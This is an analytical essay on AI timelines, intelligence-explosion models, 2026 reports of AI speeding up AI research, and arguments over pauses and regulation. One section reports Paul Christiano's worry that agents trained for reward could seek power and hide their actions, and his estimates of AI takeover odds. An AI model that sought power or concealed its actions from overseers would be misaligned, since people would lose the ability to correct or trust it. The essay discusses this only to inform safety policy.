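
If timelines are ten or twenty years, slower work becomes worthwhile. Diplomats have time to negotiate treaties, and governments can build new institutions and train their own experts. Forethought mentions outreach to school and university students, and support for candidates for state or junior national office, who could later rise to more powerful posts. It also mentions building an AI safety field in China, which would take a long time and would matter more if China came to lead. New fields can grow a great deal in a decade. When Ord met the researcher Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what the term meant.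 The field now has hundreds of practitioners.

Some choices that make sense if timelines are short can backfire if they are long. Shares in today's leading AI companies are a good way for a donor to build up money if AI arrives soon, but over 20 years a crash or a new competitor could wipe out the gains. A campaigner who announces that the world will change by 2028 may win attention now but lose credibility if the prediction fails.

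### Planning for a range of dates

Ord argues in the same essay for Forethought that most people shouldn't choose between short and long timelines. Informed people disagree so much that making a narrow forecast means assuming that equally capable people are almost certainly wrong. Many of those people also hold broad forecasts. Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 implied a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current American presidential term, 35% in the next term, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. By that forecast, a planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

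A minister who is unsure when advanced AI will arrive isn't justified in assuming the most convenient date. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for the experts to agree is no better, since they probably won't agree until only crude responses are left.

Ord therefore wants governments and universities to hedge by putting more effort into early scenarios than their probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for those. But he suspects that specialists may have gone beyond hedging and started betting on an early date, and that they may be neglecting projects that take five years or more. A book, for example, needs about five years to be written, published and widely read. Ord gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps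 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that transformative AI arrives first.

The size of that discount depends on the forecast. A writer who thought there was a 60% chance of AI arriving first would count only 40% of the book's value. A book three times as valuable as the writer's best quick project would still be worth 1.2 times as much after the discount, so short timelines rule out ordinary long projects more easily than exceptional ones.

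The argument from disagreement is limited because some forecasters have better records than others. Superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress the most, so their doubts should probably count for less. This is a reason to move a broad forecast earlier, but not to narrow it.

A broad forecast also affects which plans are worth making. By 2035 the leading companies and the world order could be different, there could be mass unemployment, and China could be ahead in chips. A plan that relies on knowing the present heads of three companies would be much less useful then, but laws that are politically impossible today might be easy to pass.

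### Investments that pay off on any timeline

Hedging costs less when the same investment helps in several scenarios. Sarma and colleagues distinguish such investments from policies that make sense only on a particular timeline. Governments need technical experts, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track capabilities and forums for international coordination whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, and even if it comes from a quite different technique. By contrast, the case for strict near-term safety requirements depends on it arriving early, and the case for a wait-and-see approach to helping workers depends on it arriving late.

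The decision rule shows why the first kind can be a good choice. Suppose the chances are still 30% and 70%, and a testing programme has a leverage of 1.5 on short timelines and 0.8 on long ones. It is worth 0.45 plus 0.56, or 1.01. That is more than a project with a leverage of 3 on short timelines alone (0.9) or one with a leverage of 1 on long timelines alone (0.7).

For policies that do depend on the date, Sarma and colleagues would base action on different evidence in each area. Security measures should respond to what AI can demonstrably do, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even before anyone sells it. Here they would assume the earlier of the plausible dates. Support for research and training should continue whatever the forecasts say, since stopping and restarting it is costly. Help for displaced workers can wait until wages or employment fall, but governments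 must prepare to provide it beforehand, because expanding unemployment insurance and retraining takes years of legislative and administrative work.

They also suggest signs that should make planners reconsider a late date, such as AI completing by itself software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. They advise against tying automatic responses to such signs, because AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that their designers expected to last for years, and policy didn't change dramatically. But that history could equally support automatic responses. If officials ignored earlier milestones because nothing obliged them to act, another list of signs to watch may achieve little.

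Even an investment that is useful on any timeline has to be ready before AI arrives. A testing institute that needs three years to hire staff and get access to models would be of little use if AI arrived in 2027. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of their preparations wouldn't be ready in time on the shortest timelines, and they recommend starting immediately with the quickest. A government might therefore borrow experts from universities this year and create permanent posts for them later.

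### Preparing too early or too late

A common argument for early preparation is that preparing too late does much more harm than preparing too early. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies could deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, governments will have paid for experts and testing laboratories sooner than necessary, but these will have been useful anyway. Katja Grace reasons similarly that under-regulation is the greater danger, since badly designed rules would very often just slow AI down by accident.

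Sarma and colleagues also set out the opposing case, that early action has drawbacks which are easy to miss. Money spent on speculative dangers can't go to present ones. Rules that are expensive to follow favour large companies over startups, and restrictions on open-source development can concentrate power in a few laboratories. Poorly drafted rules may also hinder defensive uses of AI. Early action can deter researchers from pursuing some inventions, and nobody can count the ones lost. The argument for early action can also justify almost any precaution if the imagined catastrophe is large enough.

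Whether a precaution's benefits outweigh its downsides depends on how likely early AI is and how well the precaution works. Suppose early AI would do 100 units of harm to an unprepared world, and a testing programme has a one in ten chance of preventing it. If AI comes early, the programme prevents 10 units of harm on average. If its downsides amount to 1 unit, it is worth having whenever the chance of early AI is above 10%. Strict rules that work equally well but have downsides of 4 units are worth having only when the chance is above 40%.

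Grace could reply that human extinction is far worse than 100 units of harm, which would bring both thresholds close to zero. This is a good answer to complaints about compliance costs, but not to the worry that a rule might fail, or might make the catastrophe more likely by concentrating power, because the size of the catastrophe counts just as heavily against a rule that raises the risk. The argument from unequal harms is therefore most convincing for measures like testing and monitoring, which are cheap, easy to reverse and unlikely to do harm.

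### Kokotajlo and Erdil on what to do

The discussion between Kokotajlo and Erdil in November 2026 shows that people can disagree widely about timelines and still agree on what to do. Patel had expected a debate but found much more agreement. Both wanted society to have a serious plan, and both thought America should stop antagonising China if a safe outcome is likely to need a global treaty.

One reason is that their headline dates, 2027 and 2040, make them look further apart than they are. They agreed that their estimates of the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 were not hugely different, at about 20% for Erdil and more than 50% for Kokotajlo. Ord noticed a similar overlap in forecasts that the two men and Ajeya Cotra made in 2023, when their medians were also far apart. Erdil also predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, an online video game store,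 and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

Erdil also has reason to prepare for being wrong. He told Epoch AI that some of his earlier predictions were too conservative, including one that AI would take about twice as long as it did to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The other reason is that many precautions are worth taking at either probability. In the invented example above, the testing programme is worthwhile if the chance of early AI is at least 10%, so both men would support it. The strict rules are worthwhile only if the chance is at least 40%, so only Kokotajlo would support them. Something similar may explain why they disagree about a pause, which would require giving up far more than a plan would. But timelines can't be the whole explanation, because they also disagree about how powerful AIs would treat people, including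 how reassuring it is that current AIs mostly seem nice. Even if Erdil raised his estimate to 50%, he might still oppose a pause if he expected AI to treat us well.

Timelines are a big crux for some decisions but not for others. A minister can decide whether to fund model testing without knowing which forecaster is right. Patel began the conversation by calling timelines a big crux, but others think the field spends too much time on them. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reports that almost every discussion of AI safety in San Francisco centres on whether AI will soon start improving itself explosively, and has grown sceptical that this is the right discussion to have.

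The best career choice depends on how much more effective a person's work would be on short timelines than on long ones. At Erdil's 20%, work on short timelines is the better choice only if it is more than four times as effective, while at 50% it only has to be more effective. A senior security engineer who could protect a company's model weights next month might be ten times as useful on short timelines, and should work on them under either forecast. A graduate whose work would be only twice as useful on short timelines should take the urgent job if Kokotajlo is right, and the longer training if Erdil is.

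## How quickly AI could improve once it does AI research

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about whether AI that does AI research would soon set off an intelligence explosion. Each system could build a better successor, but this could slow down because ideas get harder to find, experiments need chips, and people may still have to do some of the work. Mathematical models of this feedback loop go back to the 1980s. By 2026, AI companies were using AI for enough of their research that outsiders could look for signs of the loop.

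### Two definitions of a fast takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from about human level to far beyond it. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A fast takeoff takes "minutes, hours, or days" (quoted in Luuk, 2026, *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*), a moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries.

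Paul Christiano proposed a different test in 2018, based on world economic output. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. If the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year one, the takeoff is fast. World output currently takes more than 20 years to double, so everyone would notice a four-year doubling.

The two definitions can classify the same takeoff in opposite ways. Suppose a company's AI goes from human level to superintelligence in five days, but robots, factories and power stations take years to build. Output might double over four years before it first doubles within a single year. That takeoff is fast by Bostrom's definition and slow by Christiano's. Now suppose AI needs 30 years to get from human level to superintelligence, and governments ban its commercial use for the first 20. When they lift the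 ban, output doubles within a year. This takeoff is slow by Bostrom's definition and fast by Christiano's.

Bostrom's definition is about how long people have to react once AI matches humans, and Christiano's is about whether the economy changes enough beforehand to warn people. Most recent models address whether AI software would improve faster and faster if AI did the research, and don't directly describe either the time to react or the warning.

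### The feedback model

Suppose the number of chips stays fixed and AI does all the research. Software efficiency is how much useful work the chips can do with the current software. Doubling it lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, who then look for ways to raise it further.

That workforce could be very large. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. A model produces about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. If models reached expert level at today's running costs, OpenAI's chips could therefore do the work of about 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower.

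Chan and colleagues start from a standard economic model of innovation, as does Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*:

dA/dt = c · R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here dA/dt is the rate at which efficiency improves, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures the returns to research effort. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the rate of progress, but if λ is lower, the gain is smaller because the extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves.

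Because AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, R is proportional to A. Substituting A for R makes the rate of improvement proportional to A^(1+λ−β), and dividing by A gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1, because the growing research workforce then more than offsets the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

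For example, take β = 0.5 and suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. If r is 2, then λ is 1 and the growth rate is proportional to the square root of A. Each doubling of A makes growth 1.41 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 0.71 times as long. The doublings take 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 months and so on, so even an unlimited number of them would take about 20 months in total.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold gain | Total time for endless doublings |
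|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | About 20 months | About 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.93 times as long | 3.7 years | About 7.5 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years | No limit |
| 0.8 | 1.07 times as long | 7 years | No limit |

If r is below 1, progress doesn't accelerate, but software can still improve a great deal. At 0.8, each doubling of efficiency takes 7% longer than the last, yet software becomes a thousand times more efficient in seven years. If r is just above 1, growth accelerates very slowly. With an r of 2, growth is ten times as fast as at the start once efficiency has risen a hundredfold. With an r of 1.2, efficiency has to rise ten-billionfold first, and software may well run out of possible improvements before then.

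Tom Davidson's older model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, also accounted for growing spending on chips. It measured takeoff as the time between AI being able to do 20% of cognitive work, weighted by economic value, and being able to do all of it. Davidson's central estimate was about three years. The model was influential, but he had to choose its inputs before AI agents were doing much research. He has since worked on newer models and is one of Chan's co-authors.

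### Why real limits come first

In the equation, efficiency reaches infinity on a definite date if r stays above 1. Ord doubts that anybody in the field believes this will happen. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but a real feedback loop has steps: AI researchers have an idea, test it, train a new model and put it to work. Ord calls the length of one cycle the generation time.

In the example with r at 2, the third doubling takes three months, which is about as long as a large training run can take today. The fifteenth would take a day and a half. If every cycle takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so efficiency never becomes infinite. Growth can still be faster than exponential, because each cycle may bring a larger gain than the one before.

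Companies can avoid some of the delay. Chan and colleagues mention repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch, and making training more efficient. Nobody knows how much delay these methods can remove. They also note that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches computational and physical limits. The takeoff depends on how much AI improves before that happens, and there is very little evidence about where the limits are.

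### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how quickly software improved in the past with how quickly research effort grew. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) uses figures in which, each year, research staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold and the computation needed for a given level of performance fell about 2.5-fold. The ratio of those growth rates gives an r of 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52.

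Tadepalli also lists earlier estimates from Ho and Whitfill (2025), who found 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision, and from Erdil and colleagues (2024), who found 0.83 for computer chess. Most central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges also include values below 1.

The result also depends on the separate values of λ and β. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results across three areas of AI research to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas Ord and Tadepalli both assume that λ can't exceed 1, because some work is duplicated. With λ lowered to 1 and r unchanged, the tenfold speedup would take about 23 months.

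The estimates of r may be too high because companies' computing power grew rapidly over the same years, and some of the gains attributed to researchers may have been possible only with larger computers. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. But the estimates could instead be too low, because most leave out the large improvements made after a model's initial training.

Tadepalli's more basic objection to the feedback model is that it treats a large number of weak researchers as equivalent to one excellent researcher. The model implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do AI research better than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. Ord makes the related point that more efficient software increases the number of AI researchers without making any of them more intelligent. He therefore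 calls the modelled process a labour explosion, and thinks the real process could be faster because AI could also work on raising its own intelligence.

Tadepalli's model separates efficiency from capability, which here means the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. An explosion needs both to improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do slow down the rest of the research. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the number of AI researchers doesn't grow.

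Tadepalli uses METR's data on task length to estimate the returns for capability at 3.45, well above 1. The returns for efficiency are only 1.07, so efficiency is more likely to be the constraint that prevents an explosion. An explosion occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's 200,000 simulations, which drew their inputs from the range of published evidence. The share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments.

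### Chips, physical experiments and judgement

Twenty million AI researchers would still have to share the same chips for their experiments. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that whether an explosion happens depends on how easily research labour can replace computing power. An explosion is possible if better thinking can make up for fewer experiments. If labour is a poor substitute for computing power, extra researchers eventually add almost nothing, and an explosion would require conditions so favourable that a constant number of human researchers could have caused one on their own.

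The evidence is mixed. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that an explosion isn't possible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient software wouldn't solve that problem, because it would reduce the compute needed for both by the same factor. But researchers already predict how large models will behave from tests on much smaller ones, and AI might improve these predictions. If small tests reliably showed what would work at full size, the shortage of chips would matter much less. Companies have the most data on how often ideas that succeed on small models fail on large ones.

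Another objection is that experiments in the physical world are slow. Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, simulated agents that searched for useful discoveries by testing hypotheses. Greater intelligence helped an agent choose what to test but did not make the tests faster. Even an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in a laboratory, compared with 9.4 units when they were a hundred times faster, as in software. This partly reflects how Luuk set up the simulation, since a more intelligent scientist might also find a quicker test or run many at once. But some processes, such as growing cells or watching patients for side effects, are hard to speed up.

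AI research is mostly digital, so slow laboratory work would do little to stop AI from improving its own software, and Luuk accepts that the argument is weaker there. Slow physical work would do more to limit what a superintelligence could do next, since the AI would have to wait for drug trials and for new chip factories, which take years to build. A takeoff could therefore be fast by Bostrom's definition and slow by Christiano's.

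The objection about judgement applies directly to AI research. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that research stalls wherever the models are weakest, for instance where they have poor judgement or can't check their own work. A model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make its user 100 times as productive. Schulman also described a cycle in which a new model amazes people, some call it AGI, and after a month or so it starts to feel dumb.

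Patel thinks AI research needs less of this judgement than it seems to. Progress in the initial stage of training has come from improving language models' ability to predict text they haven't seen, an ability that is easy to measure. Patel expects AI that is unusually good at machine-learning research to make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

There is evidence for both views. In some situations, AI systems predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will succeed, and an automated system has written a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference. Yet Chan and colleagues also report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. In Tadepalli's model, such gaps needn't stop an explosion if they close fast enough. Schulman doubts whether they will.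 The trend in task length can't settle the question, because METR's tasks, unlike much research, have clear measures of success.

### What companies reported in 2026

Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic calculated this by dividing the work into 378 kinds of task, weighting each by the staff time spent on it and rating how far AI had automated it. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings and published neither the list of tasks nor the individual scores, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

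METR, an outside group with unusual access, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on an index of test scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as in the previous 19 months or so, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

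According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to take part of the conclusion on trust. One reason to trust it is that METR doesn't seem to have been looking for a substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team hadn't expected one.

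Anthropic's view was similar. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company said publicly that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. But METR relied heavily on Anthropic's data, so its estimate is only a partial check on the company's.

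A doubling of speed doesn't by itself show that AI caused it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that progress across the industry became 90% faster in April 2024, around when companies developed reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. AI was doing very little AI research then. METR measured Anthropic's speed-up against a period beginning in March 2024, so its baseline already includes most of that earlier acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's speed-up. New human ideas could still have contributed, and METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025 than they do now.

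In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research and development. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. According to Chan and colleagues, Google had already said that almost all its work on code involved AI, to a degree that depended on the task.

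The following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. According to Faisal (*DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026), Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs by itself.

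The interview doesn't necessarily contradict the October report. AI's contribution may have grown in the meantime, or AI may do a large part of the work without making the whole process much faster. Kavukcuoglu had a commercial reason to stress the success of Google's tools and, in the published accounts, gave no measurement of the speed-up. Four releases in five weeks aren't a good measure either, since a company can release several versions of similar ability. The October report is therefore better evidence of Google's overall pace, at least up to that month.

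### Why more automation can leave the pace unchanged

AI can take over a large share of the work in research without speeding it up much. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes coding ten times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the project's speed. Kwa, a METR researcher, used similar reasoning to argue that a large increase in Anthropic's code output could mean a much smaller gain for its researchers, though others at METR disagree.

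AI leads 26% of Anthropic's research. If that work stopped needing any staff time and people moved to the rest, output would rise by about a third. Doubling the speed of research would require further gains, for example from AI also helping with much of the work that people still lead.

The extra work may also be less valuable than what people did before. Teams used to write the code they needed most, but now that code takes less effort, they also try ideas they would previously have rejected. One commenter on Kwa's post reported that AI had let their company test more product ideas, but that good ones turned up about as often as before. Lee and Thompson (2026), in *The five most important debates in AI right now*, therefore consider self-improvement near only if, among other conditions, engineers can hand more work to AI without the results getting worse.

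If ideas keep getting harder to find, a laboratory needs more research effort each year just to maintain its pace. Leading companies used to add this effort by more than doubling their staff annually. If AI now supplies the increase instead, the automated share of research can rise steeply while progress continues at the old rate. Google may have seen this in October.

People who agree about how much AI helps each employee can still disagree about how much it speeds up progress. Anthropic's staff reported in April that AI made them about four times as productive, and the company estimated that doubling the overall pace would take roughly a fortyfold uplift. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, guessing that a fivefold increase in working speed would be enough. METR's later estimate fits Redwood's guess better, because if AI caused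 most of a doubling by October, then either Anthropic's staff had become several times more productive since April or doubling the pace takes much less than a fortyfold uplift.

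## What fast and slow trajectories recommend

### Warning signs and reaction time

Governments can learn from experience with AI only if warning signs come early enough for them to react. A warning sign is an observable signal, before any disaster, that a dangerous capability is near. Reaction time is the time between that signal and a countermeasure taking effect, during which governments have to notice the signal, agree on what it means, and pass and enforce a rule.

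A legislature might need 18 months to pass a law. If takeoff lasts one year, the law will arrive six months too late, even if legislators see a sign that they need it and start work on the first day. If takeoff lasts ten years, the sign can appear as late as eight and a half years in and the law can still pass before takeoff ends. If the sign appears early, legislators would have time to see how the law fails and replace it, more than once.

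An agency that already had the power to halt training might need only a month to act, which could be fast enough even in the one-year takeoff, but it would still need to know when to use that power. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes the ability to evaluate risk from the ability to hold back development, and neither is much use without the other. Slowing AI down helps in a different way, by making the takeoff longer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses this reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argues for slower capability gains so that risk prevention can keep up.

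### Preparing for a fast takeoff

People who expect a fast takeoff want governments to settle the rules before it begins. In late November 2026 Amodei proposed that governments should be able to block the training and internal use of a dangerous model, as well as its sale. He also proposed a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. That would leave some time to react in every cycle of self-improvement.

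Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how much Amodei's proposals would slow AI progress. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day version, which would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if the company kept it up throughout takeoff. The company is also delaying a large training run by six weeks, but because its research continues, the paper estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts. Even the longest delay would be too short for a law that takes 18 months, though it could give testers time to examine a model.

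Disclosure matters because the public might see very little of a fast takeoff. A company could use a model in its own research for months before selling it, and rules that apply only at release would come too late. Amodei therefore wants companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, to report serious incidents publicly, and to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Lifland supports all three proposals.

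However, disclosure can conflict with security. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic justified its redactions to METR's report by saying the evidence might help other companies develop similar techniques. Outside evaluators working within the company could see such evidence without revealing it to rivals, but the public would have to trust their judgement.

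### Christiano's case for pausing until the secrets are safe

Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026, thinks that a fast takeoff could be months away. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he argued that the six months after AI fully automates AI research could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the transformer, and that this would produce superintelligence. Companies now train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. An intelligence explosion would make that problem harder to solve and the consequences of failing to solve it worse.

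Christiano's estimates rose during the autumn. They are easy to confuse because they concern different events and rest on different assumptions about what companies will do. The September figures come from his statement. The November figures come from his interview with Patel, EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026), and a Toronto lecture that Wilkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*.

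| Date | Event | Assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Catastrophic loss of control within one year | None | 4% |
| September | Catastrophic loss of control within three years | None | 15% |
| November | Superintelligence within one year | No slowdown | About a third |
| November | AI takeover within one year | None | About 10% |
| November | AI takeover within one year | Full speed, without precautions that slow developers much | Well over 10% |
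| November | AI takeover within three years | Companies take no proactive steps | Near 50% |
| November | Misaligned AI ends or badly disrupts ordinary life within one year | None | Perhaps 20% |

In September Christiano described his figures as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano has since pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems produced in about a month, and to METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had accelerated. METR's estimate is uncertain, so it is better evidence for some increase in concern than for any exact figure.

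In the argument for a pause, a company notices in the middle of an intelligence explosion that its models are getting out of control, and wants to slow down. But if China could steal the models or the methods behind them, China could carry on at full speed, and the company might feel forced to continue too. Better security now would therefore make it easier to slow down later.

Christiano thinks current security is far too weak for this. Constantin reports him saying that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to take most of the companies' algorithmic work. Fixing the problem would take months at least, and possibly six to 12. Until then, he wants developers to stop improving their methods for pre-training (the first stage of training) and reinforcement learning.

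He singles out algorithms because they spread much more easily than hardware. A researcher can give away an important idea in one conversation. If rivals will soon have each new method anyway, a company loses less of its lead by pausing than it seems to. But rivals also do their own research, so they would still catch up somewhat during a pause.

Another objection is that companies could improve their security without stopping research. Whether that is enough depends on the trajectory. If security takes nine months to fix and dangerous AI is five years away, a company doesn't need to stop. If there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, it can't count on finishing the work in time. Christiano, speaking as a private citizen, admitted that few people share his view. He thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it.

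### Pausing now or later

The AI Futures Project goes further than Christiano. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. He then wants the American and Chinese governments to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and China were determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the technology first and believes developers can build it safely.

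Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Patel subtitled his discussion with Kokotajlo "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." This argument has some merit, because a pause needs political support to last, and voters who had seen no danger might soon want it to end. Waiting could also give safety researchers stronger models to study and use in their work. If the public would accept only one year of delay in total, that year might do more good later.

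Waiting to pause AI development makes sense only if people come to understand the danger while there is still time to act. If the first uncontrollable model arrives three months after the first one that alarms the public, and a pause takes six months to arrange, a government that waited for public alarm would act three months too late. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% and warns that the answers may come too late. The case for waiting is much stronger in a ten-year takeoff. A pause might also help people understand the danger, since it would be hard to ignore a leading company that gave up revenue because it feared its own product.

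Companies that can't get a general agreement could pause by themselves. The blogger Scott Alexander opposes the strategy of stopping unilaterally and raising awareness. In a reply that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander gives a worldwide mutual pause as his first choice and a pause among the most safety-minded companies as his second. Failing both, he wants to leave room for those companies to race ahead and use their lead to make AI safer. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, agrees that companies need a lead to afford costly precautions, and expects more reckless competitors to catch up if the leaders stop. (The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says this did not affect its views.)

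In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) replies that racing ahead for safety amounts to the same thing as racing ahead for national dominance, because in both cases a group decides it is the good side and speeds up to beat the bad one.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes a less risky way for a company to pause alone. The company would stop research on new capabilities, move the staff to safety and product work, and resume if its rivals don't follow. A three-month trial would shorten its lead by roughly three months. But Irving concedes that the company would have to judge its rivals' intentions from ambiguous evidence, which companies don't usually act on.

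A pause may also have a smaller economic cost than it seems. In an interview with Reed, Irving said that society could spend years learning to use existing models better. Slow diffusion therefore lowers that cost, although many people who expect slow diffusion see no need for a pause.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor first argued for a slow trajectory in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They distinguish inventing AI methods, turning those methods into products, and adopting the products. Each happens at its own speed, so even a sudden advance in methods could take decades to transform the economy. They expect people to remain in control of AI and consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent. They present this as the median outcome and give no probabilities.

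If they are right, regulators can adjust ordinary rules as problems appear. Suppose an AI system for hospitals sometimes recommends the wrong dose. The first few hospitals to use it would discover the fault, and regulators could change the rules before most others bought it. For catastrophic risks, the essay recommends resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. It also warns that drastic measures based on fear of superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, with harms similar to those of earlier technologies, such as inequality.

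Slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from misuse, because a criminal can use a new model the day it appears. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), a reply to the writer Derek Thompson. Thompson agrees with them about jobs but thinks AI's dangers justify extraordinary measures, because AI gains new abilities that even its developers don't foresee.

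Kapoor and Narayanan answer that defenders can use the same technology as attackers. Tools that automatically find software flaws have outperformed people for years and are free to download, and defenders now use them routinely. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such transitions can be rough, as in the early years of the internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

They call a measure more extraordinary the more it restricts activity because of anticipated harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A power to block a company's internal training before anything has gone wrong would be extraordinary in at least the first sense. That is a good reason to avoid it on a slow trajectory, but on a fast one it could be too late to act once harm has been demonstrated.

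Even on a slow trajectory, ten years of warning would help little if nobody used them to build resilience. Doing so requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government is not good at these things.

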